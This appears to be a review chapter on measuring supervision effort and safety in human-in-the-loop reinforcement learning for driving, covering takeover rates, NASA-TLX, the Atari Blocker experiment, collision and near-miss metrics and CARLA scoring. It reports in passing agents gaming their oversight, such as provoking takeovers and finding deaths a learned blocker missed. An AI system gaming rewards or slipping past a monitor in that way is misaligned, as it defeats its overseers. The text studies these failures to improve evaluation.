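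Other methods try to remove the monitoring. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a system to predict when a supervisor would step in and to ask for help at those moments. A supervisor who waits for requests can do other things, but is then not watching if the system fails to ask. In the paper's example from MetaDrive, the car ahead suddenly turned right. The supervisor thought a takeover was necessary, but an older method, which asks for help when the policy's actions are uncertain, did not predict the danger.

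### Asking supervisors about their workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at a NASA research centre in the 1980s. It has six scales:

- Mental demand: how much thinking and attention the task required.
- Physical demand: how much bodily work it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt.
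- Performance: how successful the person thinks they were.
- Effort: how hard they had to work to perform at that level.
- Frustration: how irritated or discouraged they felt.

NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six ratings. In the version that *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reproduces, a high performance rating means success, while high demand and effort ratings mean more work, so an evaluator has to reverse the performance rating before averaging.

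*Synthetic TLX* (2026) points out that people fill in the questionnaire after the task. A single score for a 50-minute run therefore cannot show whether the last ten minutes were harder than the first ten.

A low workload score can also be a bad sign. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 studies of people monitoring partly automated cars. Drivers often reported less workload than in manual driving under the same conditions that slowed their reactions. In one study, drivers reacted more slowly to an emergency with automation than without it, but reported similar workloads on the questionnaire.

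Monitoring can also feel like hard work. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Participants rated this as demanding and stressful. They also detected fewer hazards as the drive went on. Space Daily (2018), in *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, reports that they detected 30% fewer at the end than at the beginning. Their ratings may have been higher than those in the other studies because they had to search for hazards throughout, whereas many of the other drivers had little to do. In either case, evaluators need to measure reactions as well as workload.

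### Why the takeover rate can fall

HACO's takeover rate fell gradually during training, and Li and colleagues present this as growing autonomy. A simple calculation shows why the fall is not enough evidence by itself. Leaving aside unnecessary takeovers,

takeover rate = hard situations × share the policy mishandles × share the supervisor catches × steps per takeover ÷ total steps

The table applies this to an invented stretch of 20,000 steps, with 20 steps per takeover.

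| | Hard situations | Policy mishandles | Supervisor catches | Takeover rate | Mistakes not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 50% | 90% | 9% | 10 |
| The policy improves | 200 | 25% | 90% | 4.5% | 5 |
| The supervisor misses more | 200 | 50% | 45% | 4.5% | 55 |
| The scenes become easier | 100 | 50% | 90% | 4.5% | 5 |

The takeover rate halves in all three cases, but the policy has learned something in only one of them. A supervisor might miss more because of tiredness or too much trust in the policy, so a falling rate has at least four possible explanations.

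The most direct way to check whether the policy has improved is to let it drive alone through a fixed set of simulated scenes at regular intervals. Li and colleagues tested HACO's policy without a supervisor after each training iteration, and those results are much better evidence of learning than the falling takeover rate.

The size of a fall in the intervention rate is harder to interpret. *ARMADA* (2025), which describes a system for training robots while they work, reports that its human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method. But ARMADA rewinds the robot after a failure, so it needed more intervention than the earlier method in the first round, and its rate also had more room to fall.

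Takeovers may fall partly because the supervisor is getting tired. To test for this in a simulator, an evaluator can briefly replace the policy's action with a fixed mistake, such as a drift towards the kerb, and measure how long the supervisor takes to react. If reactions are slower after 45 minutes than after five, fatigue may explain some of the fall. These planted errors should stay out of the training data, because otherwise the algorithm may penalise the policy for actions it did not choose.

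The number of planted errors matters. McWilliams and Ward warn that frequent emergencies can keep people alert and so hide the decline in attention, while very few give little statistical power. They also report that attention declines mostly in the first 15 minutes of a monitoring task, so the evaluator should plant some errors near the start. A rest break can also help show whether people were tired. If the takeover rate jumps after the break although the policy and the type of scene are the same, tiredness probably explains part of the earlier fall.

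**Does the supervisor trust the policy too much?** Slow reactions to planted errors could also come from overtrust, which a break may not fix. To check, a second, rested observer who doesn't know how well the policy has done before can watch recordings of the drives and mark where they would have taken over. If the supervisor had just rested before the drives but took over far less often than the observer would have, overtrust is a more likely explanation than fatigue.

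However, supervisors are sometimes right not to intervene. Cai and colleagues describe one who left a proficient policy alone on a curve, believing it could avoid a collision. Evaluators should therefore also check what happened after the supervisor chose not to intervene. Collisions or near misses suggest overtrust, and their absence suggests that the supervisor was right to wait.

**Have the scenes become easier?** The evaluator can repeat some early scenes late in training, or calculate the takeover rate separately for each type of scene. A policy can also make its own scenes easier by driving slowly. Li and colleagues note that HACO's policies drove conservatively and often yielded at junctions, probably because supervisors tended to slow the car down when they took over. It also helps to report takeovers per kilometre, because a slow car takes more steps to cover the same road.

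The takeover rate can also fall because of the instructions given to supervisors. In Zhao and colleagues' protocol, the person fully controls the robot for the first few episodes, so the rate starts at 100% and drops as soon as that phase ends. Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors to tolerate more error as the policy improved, which also lowers the rate. Evaluators should exclude any phase of compulsory human control from the rate and report changes in the instructions.

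### When the policy learns to cause takeovers

A takeover rate can also stay high because the policy has learned to rely on the supervisor. Without its penalty for interventions, HACO's policy learned to provoke takeovers at the edge of the road. In testing, it never reached its destination, and its average return was 85, compared with 349 for the full method. This was a single run, but the difference is very large.

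The penalty solves this problem but makes the takeover rate less useful as evidence. Once a policy is trained to avoid takeovers, a falling rate shows that it is getting better at avoiding them, which is not quite the same as driving well. Telling the two apart requires tests without a supervisor.

### Proxy Value Propagation and its user study

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) encountered a simpler form of the same failure in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. They gave the policy a reward of +1 whenever a person was driving, and it learned to behave badly all the time because this kept the person in control. They could not balance this with a reward of −1 for the rejected action, because the car never carried that action out and there was no next state from which to calculate its value.

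Their method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), sets the values directly. At each step of a takeover, it trains the value estimate Q to make this sum small:

[Q(s, a_human) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_policy) + 1]²

PVP trains the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the policy's rejected action towards −1. It then spreads these values to the steps where nobody intervened by training each Q(s, a) towards γ times the best value available in the next state. With γ = 0.99, an action ten steps before a state worth 1 gets a value of about 0.90. PVP needs no reward from the simulator. Half of each training batch comes from human-controlled steps, so that rare but important corrections are not lost among the policy's own data.

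In MetaDrive, people using a keyboard drove 14,600 of PVP's 40,000 training steps, or 37%, and the trained policy reached its destination in 86% of test episodes. When Peng and colleagues also ran HACO with the keyboard, the person drove 48% of the steps and the policy succeeded in only 14% of episodes. The original HACO experiment used a steering wheel and had a takeover rate of 28% and a success rate of 83%. The keyboard may explain some of the gap between the two HACO results, but the gap is still a reason to avoid comparing effort figures from different experiments.

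The researchers then asked the supervisors about their experience. Five people took part, all of them college students in their twenties with a driving licence and experience of video games. They practised until they had completed at least ten successful episodes, and then supervised the methods in random order. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on three questions:

- Compliance: did the car do what the person intended?
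- Performance: did it learn quickly and do the task well?
- Stress: how tiring or stressful was the training? **A higher score means less stress.**

| | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Performance | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Stress (higher is better) | 3.2 ± 0.9 | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 0.9 | 4.7 ± 0.6 |

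These results suggest that the participants found PVP much less stressful than HACO. They do not show that PVP was less stressful than IWR, because the difference of 0.2 is small compared with the spread of the answers. It is also unclear how many answers each average represents, since five whole-number ratings cannot average 3.7 or 4.5. Five young people who play video games are too few, and too similar, to represent supervisors in general. The single stress question combines tiredness and stress, and it cannot separate mental demand from frustration, which NASA-TLX rates separately.

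The study is more useful for what it suggests about the causes of stress. Participants complained of cars that jittered or did something unexpected. HACO's policy chooses its actions partly at random. PVP's policy is deterministic because supervisors had found random actions exhausting to monitor and correct. When Peng and colleagues added randomness to PVP in the CARLA simulator, human-controlled steps rose from 6,600 to 12,300 and the success rate fell from 73% to 20%. A smoother policy may therefore reduce both how much supervisors have to drive and the strain of watching.

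### Handing the interventions to a machine

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, hand most of the intervening to a learned agent. They trained a real robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The agent repeatedly chooses which of three controllers should move the arm: the policy being trained, a program that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or CodePolicy, a program that carries out a structured plan for the task. The agent receives a small penalty for using either program, and a person can still override everything.

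The agent also gives the policy regular periods without help. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it, and after several passes the periods become longer. On one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate in separate tests rose from 0% to 88%. The improvement in the separate tests makes it reasonable to attribute the falling need for help to learning.

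On average, people controlled 0.77% of the training steps in UniIntervene++, compared with 54% in HIL-SERL, a method that relies on a human operator for corrections. The final success rate was 90% for UniIntervene++ and 84% for HIL-SERL. However, the person and the two helper programs together controlled 56% of the steps in UniIntervene++. The arm was therefore under outside control for about as much of the training as with HIL-SERL, but nearly all of that control came from programs.

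The 0.77% figure counts only the steps that a person controlled. The ring task took 131 minutes of training, and its human share was 0.30%, or about 24 seconds. Lin and colleagues do not report how long someone had to watch the arm or how demanding that was. If a person had to be ready to override it throughout, the supervision time was more than two hours. McWilliams and Ward found that attention declines in this kind of task, where someone waits a long time for a rare event.

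The figure also excludes preparation, such as recording the demonstrations and setting up CodePolicy for each task. That work matters because the final success rate was zero on both tasks where the researchers removed CodePolicy.

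## How is safety measured during training and after the supervisor has gone?

Attempts to hand the supervisor's job to a program go back at least to *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). The aim was to train agents that would never cause a catastrophe, even while learning. The paper defines a catastrophe as the result of an action that the human overseer would not accept under any circumstances. The experiment's safety record looked very different depending on when and how one counted catastrophes.

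### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

The researchers chose one catastrophe for each of three Atari games. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level.

For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each action the person blocked. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker supervised the rest of training, which took 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

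Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fifty-fold, from one death in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. In this game an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker did not stop it there, probably because the corner looked unlike anything in its training data, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. An evaluation that ended after 15 million frames would have missed this failure. The researchers spent 20 minutes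 correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and trained it again, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

Human time was another obstacle. The Blocker for Pong needed 120 examples of catastrophic actions. Early in training, one observation in 166 provided an example, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting them took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 provided an example, so collecting 120 would take 110 days of continuous watching.

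Saunders and colleagues also counted the catastrophes that the agent attempted and the Blocker prevented. This count is useful for supervised driving too, because collisions during training depend on both the person and the policy, whereas attempted collisions depend much more on the policy. The evaluator can't tell from a takeover alone whether it prevented a collision, but in a simulator they can find out by returning to the moment of the takeover and letting the policy continue driving.

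### What HACO's safety bound assumes

The catastrophes in the Atari experiment were all ones that a person could prevent at the last moment. HACO's theoretical bound on training risk depends on a similar condition. It limits V, the expected number of unsafe steps while the person and the policy share the driving, with later steps counting for less. With ε in place of the printed ε², as the proof implies, the bound is

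V ≤ [ ε + κ + γεK′/(1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

The three human factors are all defined for the worst state. ε is the highest probability that the person's own action is unsafe, κ measures the size of the set of unsafe actions the person would let through, and K′ measures the size of the set of all actions they would let through.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) describes EGPO, the method from which HACO developed. EGPO's bound also contains ε rather than ε².

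The proof starts from the risk when the person drives alone, which is at most ε/(1 − γ), and adds the risk from the policy's unblocked actions. An unblocked action can be unsafe immediately, which κ covers, or lead to a state in which the person later makes a mistake, which the K′ term covers.

The K′ term makes the bound very loose. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99 and both error rates at one in a thousand, the bound was about 10, while V could not exceed 100 even if every step were unsafe. A more direct argument gives a tighter bound. Let κ be the probability that the policy proposes an unsafe action and the person lets it through. Every executed action comes from the policy or the person, so the probability that it is unsafe is at most ε + κ. This gives V ≤ (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers.

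By the same argument, the expected number of unsafe steps in a run of N steps is at most N(ε + κ). HACO had about 30 violations in 30,000 steps. If each violation was one unsafe step, ε + κ must have been at least about one in a thousand.

Both versions require the error rates to hold in every state the car reaches. If the car is heading for a wall too fast to stop, every action is unsafe and ε is 1, so the supervisor must take over early enough to keep the car out of such states. The rates must also hold for the whole run. If a supervisor is attentive for 40 minutes and then tired for ten, κ is the rate for the last ten minutes. A slow reaction counts as a failure to intervene because the formula has no separate term for delay. Planted errors can reveal fatigue and also give an estimate of κ.

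### Total violations and the rate of violations

Researchers measure training safety by counting collisions. HACO and SAC with reward shaping produced about equally safe final policies, but how much they differed in safety during training depends on how one counts the collisions.

| | Training steps | Total violations | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.76 |
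| HACO | 30,000 | 30.14 | 1.00 |

SAC's total is about 92 times HACO's, but its rate per step is only 2.8 times as high. The rest of the difference arises because SAC needed 33 times as many training steps.

The total number of collisions measures how much damage it took to produce the finished policy, so it is the right figure for someone who has to pay for each one. The collision rate measures how dangerous training was while it lasted, which matters more to a person standing nearby. At ten steps per second, HACO's rate is one collision every 100 seconds, so the supervisor was far from preventing them all.

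The rates alone would still understate the benefit of supervision, because SAC's figure averages the dangerous beginning of training with hundreds of thousands of later steps in which the policy drives fairly well. Suppose that SAC had 15 collisions per 1,000 steps in its first 100,000 steps and 1.4 per 1,000 in the remaining 900,000. Its overall average would be 2.76 per 1,000, as in the table, but it would have had 450 collisions in its first 30,000 steps, 15 times as many as HACO had in the same number of steps. The two SAC rates in this example are invented, and a real comparison requires the number of collisions in the first 30,000 steps of each run.

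The pattern was similar when a person supervised EGPO on a single map. The car had 6.14 collisions in 15,000 steps, compared with 452.5 in 185,000 steps for SAC-Lagrangian. SAC-Lagrangian therefore had about 74 times as many collisions in total and about 6 times as many per step.

The violation rate also depends on which steps are counted. HG-DAgger had 38 violations in 50,000 steps, or 0.77 per 1,000, which is lower than HACO's rate. However, 30,000 of those steps were the demonstrations it started from. If all the violations happened in the 20,000 steps of supervised training, the rate for those steps was 1.9 per 1,000, nearly twice HACO's.

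In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) report safety separately for each third of training, which shows how dangerous the beginning is. They expect the most exploration in the first third. They also measure the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. In their example, two agents have about the same total number of steps in a forbidden zone, but one stays there for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. For a car, this measure suits lasting violations, such as driving over the lane marking, better than collisions, which are momentary.

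Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning, measure how far an agent exceeds its cost limit over the whole of training:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0) / d

C(t) is the average cost per episode after t steps of training, and d is the limit. If the limit is 25 and the policy's average cost is 50 for half of training and 20 for the other half, the result is 0.5. On a task in which a simulated humanoid must keep below a speed limit, all four safe-learning methods tested finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. One weakness of the measure is that it ignores every cost below the limit, so with a limit of 25, an agent with an average cost of 24 per episode throughout training gets a perfect score of zero.

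### Testing the policy alone

A low collision count in training may be due entirely to the supervisor, so the policy has to be tested without one. It also has to be tested in new scenes, because after many drives through the same 50 scenes it may have learned where each traffic cone stands, and this knowledge is useless elsewhere. HACO's tests met both conditions.

Li and colleagues repeated them after every training iteration, which is a good way to follow progress. But if a researcher tests 30 versions of a policy on the same scenes and reports the one with the fewest collisions, that result may simply be due to luck. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the chosen version on a third set of scenes that they haven't used before.

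The policy must also stop learning before the final test. In the Atari experiment, the researchers counted how often an agent that had already mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe.

| | Share of episodes with an attempt, still learning | Share of episodes with an attempt, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses partly at random | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Agent always takes its preferred action | 7.9% | 0% |

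Saunders and colleagues attribute the continuing attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. The agent rarely experienced the penalty by then, so it forgot it and had to relearn it. While learning continued, the probability that the agent assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and if the car keeps learning after the supervisor has left, someone has to repeat the tests.

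### Collisions per episode, kilometre or hour

Most driving experiments report violations per episode, which can make a bad policy look reasonable. In an EGPO experiment without the mechanism that discourages takeovers, the policy drove off the road in every test and never reached its destination. It averaged only 1.00 violations per episode because each episode ended with the first failure. The expert program that supervised the training averaged 1.26, although it reached its destination in 86% of episodes.

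Dividing violations by distance travelled reverses the order of the two policies. The return in this experiment consists mainly of metres travelled towards the destination. It averaged 38 for the failed policy and 392 for the expert, whose return included a bonus of 20 for arriving. The failed policy therefore had roughly 26 violations per kilometre, and the expert had between three and four.

Counting collisions per hour favours slow cars. If two cars each have two collisions per kilometre, one driving at 40 km/h and the other at 20 km/h, the faster car has 80 collisions per hour and the slower one 40, even though both would have the same number on the same journey. Collisions per kilometre is usually the better measure because people use cars to get somewhere. It does not work for a car that hardly moves, which may have no collisions but also cover no useful distance. None of these simulator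 figures can be used as crash rates for public roads, partly because the simulated scenes are deliberately full of obstacles.

A collision rate does not measure severity, whichever denominator is used. In HACO's experiment, every collision adds 1 to the cost, whether the car brushes a traffic cone or drives into another vehicle at full speed. A policy could halve its cost by avoiding cones and still hit just as many cars. Severity also depends on speed, since a car at 60 km/h has nine times the kinetic energy it has at 20 km/h. The evaluator can record what the car hit and how fast it was going, and report the collisions in separate groups. This is more informative than a single weighted score, which would require someone to decide how many collisions with cones are equivalent to one with a pedestrian.

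### Near misses

A policy that has no collisions in 50 test drives may have been careful or lucky, and near misses help to tell these apart. The commonest measure is time to collision (TTC). *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to work by Hayward in 1972. For one car following another, it is

TTC = gap / closing speed

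Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres behind another car travelling at 12 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so the time to collision (TTC) is 15/8, or about 1.9 seconds. If the evaluator has set a threshold of 2 seconds, this counts as a near miss.

Time to collision (TTC) does not capture some dangers. If one car follows another 5 metres behind and both travel at 20 metres per second, the gap is not shrinking, so the TTC is infinite. But if the car in front brakes, the one behind has almost no time to react. Time headway, the time the following car needs to reach the other car's present position, captures this danger because it is only 0.25 seconds here.

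At junctions, evaluators can use post-encroachment time (PET). *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines this as the time between one road user leaving an area where their paths cross and another entering it. If a cyclist leaves the area 12.0 seconds into the drive and the car enters it at 12.7 seconds, the PET is 0.7 seconds. TTC may miss this event. If both keep a constant speed, the cyclist gets across in time, so the calculation never predicts a collision. However, PET is available only after the event and only when paths cross.

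*Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) combines TTC and PET with the braking a vehicle would need to avoid a collision. In the example with the 15-metre gap, the car behind would have to slow down by at least 8²/(2 × 15), or 2.1 m/s², if the car in front kept its speed. The study takes the most dangerous value of each measure across all vehicles and moments in a scenario, so a long, uneventful drive can't hide a dangerous moment. However, longer scenarios tend to have worse values, so the scenarios being compared should be about equally long.

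Near misses can reveal differences that collisions do not. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) tested a driving program that learned from human drivers in Las Vegas. When they removed one of its inputs, a measure of how abruptly the car's acceleration changes, its collision score stayed at 0.001 but its tailgating score rose from 0.015 to 0.029. These tests replayed recorded traffic that did not react to the car, so a recorded vehicle could hit it from behind if it drove more slowly than the human had. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore regard the scores as a lower limit on the program's safety.

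Evaluators should set the near-miss thresholds before the test and count each near miss once, however many time steps it lasts. They should also check that policies with more near misses have more collisions, because a policy that overtakes quickly but precisely may have many short times to collision (TTCs) and few crashes.

### The worst episodes

An average can also hide how collisions are spread across episodes. Here are ten invented test episodes for each of two policies, with a cost limit of 1.

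| | Collisions in each episode | Mean | Mean of the two worst episodes | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 8 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Policy B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |

Both policies satisfy the limit on average. The mean of the two worst episodes is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Eckel and colleagues define as

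CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z | Z ≥ VaR_α(Z) ]

Z is the cost of an episode. VaR_α, the value at risk, is the cost at which the worst share α of episodes begins, and CVaR is the average cost of episodes that cost at least that much. In the table, α is 20%. With so few episodes and so many equal values, averaging the worst 20% directly is simplest.

Policy A completes most episodes without a collision but has eight collisions in one episode, which CVaR reveals. Policy B has a collision in nine episodes out of ten. Policy A's bad episode may be due to a type of junction it cannot handle, which an engineer might be able to fix. CVaR alone therefore cannot establish which policy is the safer choice, because that also depends on how severe the collisions are and what caused the bad episode. The evaluator should report the share of collision-free episodes alongside CVaR.

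There are other ways to limit the tail. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a constraint that limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, this probability is 10% for Policy A and zero for Policy B. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the average excess over a chosen budget, so an episode that exceeds the budget by seven counts seven times as much as one that exceeds it by one. With a budget of 1, the average excess is 0.7 for Policy A and zero for Policy B.

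All these measures need a lot of data. In a test of 50 episodes, the worst 2% is a single episode, so one more bad episode could change the result completely.

### What can a test without failures prove?

Suppose that a policy completes n test episodes without a collision. Let p be the true probability of at least one collision in an episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability that all n are clean is

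(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n test drives without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 drives without a failure, the limit is about 6%. A policy that crashes in one drive out of 17 would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. Showing that a policy fails in fewer than one drive in 1,000 takes about 3,000 drives without a failure. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would then need about 4,700 drives to support the same claim.

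The rule also works for distance if collisions occur at a constant rate. A thousand kilometres without a collision gives an upper limit of three collisions per thousand kilometres.

Independence between episodes is the condition evaluators most easily break. If a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, and the simulator repeats a scene exactly, repeating a drive adds no information. Running 50 scenes ten times each therefore counts as 50 episodes, and the limit on the failure rate stays at 6% instead of falling to 0.6%. The scenes must also be a random sample of the conditions the claim covers, so 3,000 drives without a failure in dry weather provide no limit on the failure rate in rain.

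It takes more driving to observe a failure in a safer policy, just as the Atari supervisors would have needed 110 days to collect examples from a careful agent. Evaluators can get information sooner by counting near misses or testing on deliberately difficult scenes, but converting those results into an ordinary collision rate requires further assumptions.

### How recent benchmarks report safety

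Most benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning still evaluate policies by their average cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used collection of simulated tasks, divides each policy's cost by the cost limit and reports whether the policy complied. A value of 0.8 means the policy's cost was 80% of the limit.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a standard procedure for policies that learn from recorded data. It tests each of three training runs on 20 episodes and calls the policy safe if the average cost stays within a limit. The limit for MetaDrive is 5, so if the cost counted collisions as in HACO's experiment, a car could average five collisions per drive and still pass. The paper notes that its results do not show that every state was safe. Even if 20 episodes had no cost at all, the true share of episodes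 with a violation could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Tomilin and colleagues test more thoroughly, using ten training runs for most results and 128 episodes for each final policy. They call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. By this standard, PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty for violations during training, was safe on 96% of the benchmark's tasks, averaged over three levels of difficulty. Ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, was safe on 12%.

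The 96% is a share of tasks, not the share of episodes without a violation. The meaning of 25 also varies by task. In one, the cost rises by a fixed amount whenever a robot's foot touches the floor, and in another it depends on how far a foot enters a forbidden zone. Even ordinary PPO stayed within the limit on two of the easiest tasks, so passing them is no evidence that a method has learned to be safe.

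Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method selects during training keeps its expected cost within the limit. This covers the learning period as well as the final policy, which is more than most benchmarks check. Because the guarantee applies to the average cost, an individual drive can still exceed the limit.

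## How should driving performance be weighed against safety?

A car that never moves would satisfy almost any limit on collisions, so an evaluator needs to measure how well a policy drives as well as how safely. If one policy crashes less often but another reaches its destination more often, the evaluator has to choose between them.

### What counts as good driving?

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure this. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, went through about 100 studies that used the CARLA simulator and counted 95 different metrics. Their table of metrics that at least five studies used has only eleven entries. The main kinds of performance metric are:

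| Metric | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The sum of rewards in an episode | It depends on the reward function and the length of the road |
| Success rate | The share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination | Stopping one metre short counts the same as crashing at the start |
| Route completion | The percentage of the route that the car covers | It ignores how the car drove |
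| Speed | Average speed, or time to finish | It favours reckless driving |
| Comfort | Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) or the smoothness of steering | A stationary car is perfectly comfortable |
| Disturbance to traffic | How much the car disrupts the vehicles behind it | Many versions measure only the car's own acceleration |

The review lists 44 studies under success rate, and 22 of them appear under neither collision rate nor infraction rate (though the lists may be incomplete). In more than half of those 22, an episode ends when the car collides, so a crash lowers the success rate. But a reader can't tell how many failures were crashes and how many were timeouts.

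Return is even more common, appearing in 54 studies, and is harder to interpret. In Li and colleagues' experiment, SAC with reward shaping had a higher average return (387) than the human expert (358), although the expert reached the destination more often and had less than a quarter as many collisions. The expert drove on the training roads and the policy on the test roads, so differences in route length may explain part of the gap in return. The reward also increases with speed, and a careful driver goes slower.

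### CARLA's driving score

Some evaluators combine several metrics into one number. CARLA runs a public leaderboard that ranks driving programs on the same routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines its main metric, the driving score, as

driving score = R × P, with P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the route completion in percent, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type:

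| Infraction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.7 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.6 |
| Running a red light | 0.4 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.4 |
| Failing to get past a blockage within four minutes | 0.4 |
| Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic | Up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 |

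Suppose a car completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs two red lights. The infractions add up to 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.5, so P is 1/2.5 = 0.4 and the driving score is 80 × 0.4 = 32.

The coefficients contain value judgements. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, more than the 45 given to a car that commits no infractions but stops for good after 45% of the route. Each repeated infraction also deducts fewer points. On a completed route, hitting one pedestrian deducts 50 points, a second deducts 17 and a third deducts 8.

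The overall result is the average of the route scores, which can differ from average completion multiplied by average penalty. If a car completes one route with P = 0.2 and drives 20% of another without an infraction, it scores 20 on both, so its overall score is 20. Multiplying the averages (60% and 0.6) would give 36.

Until March 2025, the leaderboard used a different formula, in which each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets this factor at 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. CARLA's organisers changed the formula because entrants had discovered that they could score higher by ending a drive early. The effect is easy to reproduce with a car that hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route:

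| | Stops after 40% of the route | Drives the whole route |
|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 40 × 0.6² = 14.4 | 100 × 0.6⁵ = 7.8 |
| New formula | 40 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 16.7 | 100 / (1 + 5 × 0.7) = 22.2 |

Stopping early can still raise a car's score under the new formula if the danger is at the end of the route. A car that has driven 90% of the route without an infraction scores 90 if it stops there but 50 if it goes on and hits a pedestrian at the last junction, and in that case stopping is the better choice.

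### Why a low violation count means little

A car that never moves can rank first on violations despite a driving score of zero. Li and colleagues produced such a car when they replaced HACO's graded intervention penalty with a flat one. Behavioural cloning gave a similar result in *From Learning to Mastery*, which introduces H-DSAC, a human-in-the-loop method.

| Experiment | Driver | Violations per episode | Success rate | Return |
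|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Full method | 0.79 | 83% | 349 |
| HACO | Flat penalty | 0.42 | 0% | 23 |
| H-DSAC | Full method | 0.31 | 83% | 353 |
| H-DSAC | Behavioural cloning | 0.12 | 0% | 59 |
| H-DSAC | Human demonstrator | 0.39 | 97% | 378 |

Judged by violations alone, behavioural cloning was more than three times as safe as the human it imitated. Li and colleagues report that the flat-penalty version of HACO stayed at its starting point in the tests, yet by the same measure it was almost twice as safe as the full method. Its 0.42 violations per episode probably came from other vehicles hitting it.

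Distance puts the HACO figures in perspective. If one point of return is roughly one metre, the flat-penalty car had about 18 violations per kilometre and the full method between two and three. (The flat-penalty result comes from a single run, but a success rate of zero leaves little room for doubt.)

Researchers should therefore always report violation counts alongside a success rate or a distance. When safety and performance conflict, they may assign a penalty to each violation, set a limit on violations, or report the trade-off and let the reader choose.

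### Putting a price on each violation

A weighted sum combines the two results into one score:

score = return − w × violations

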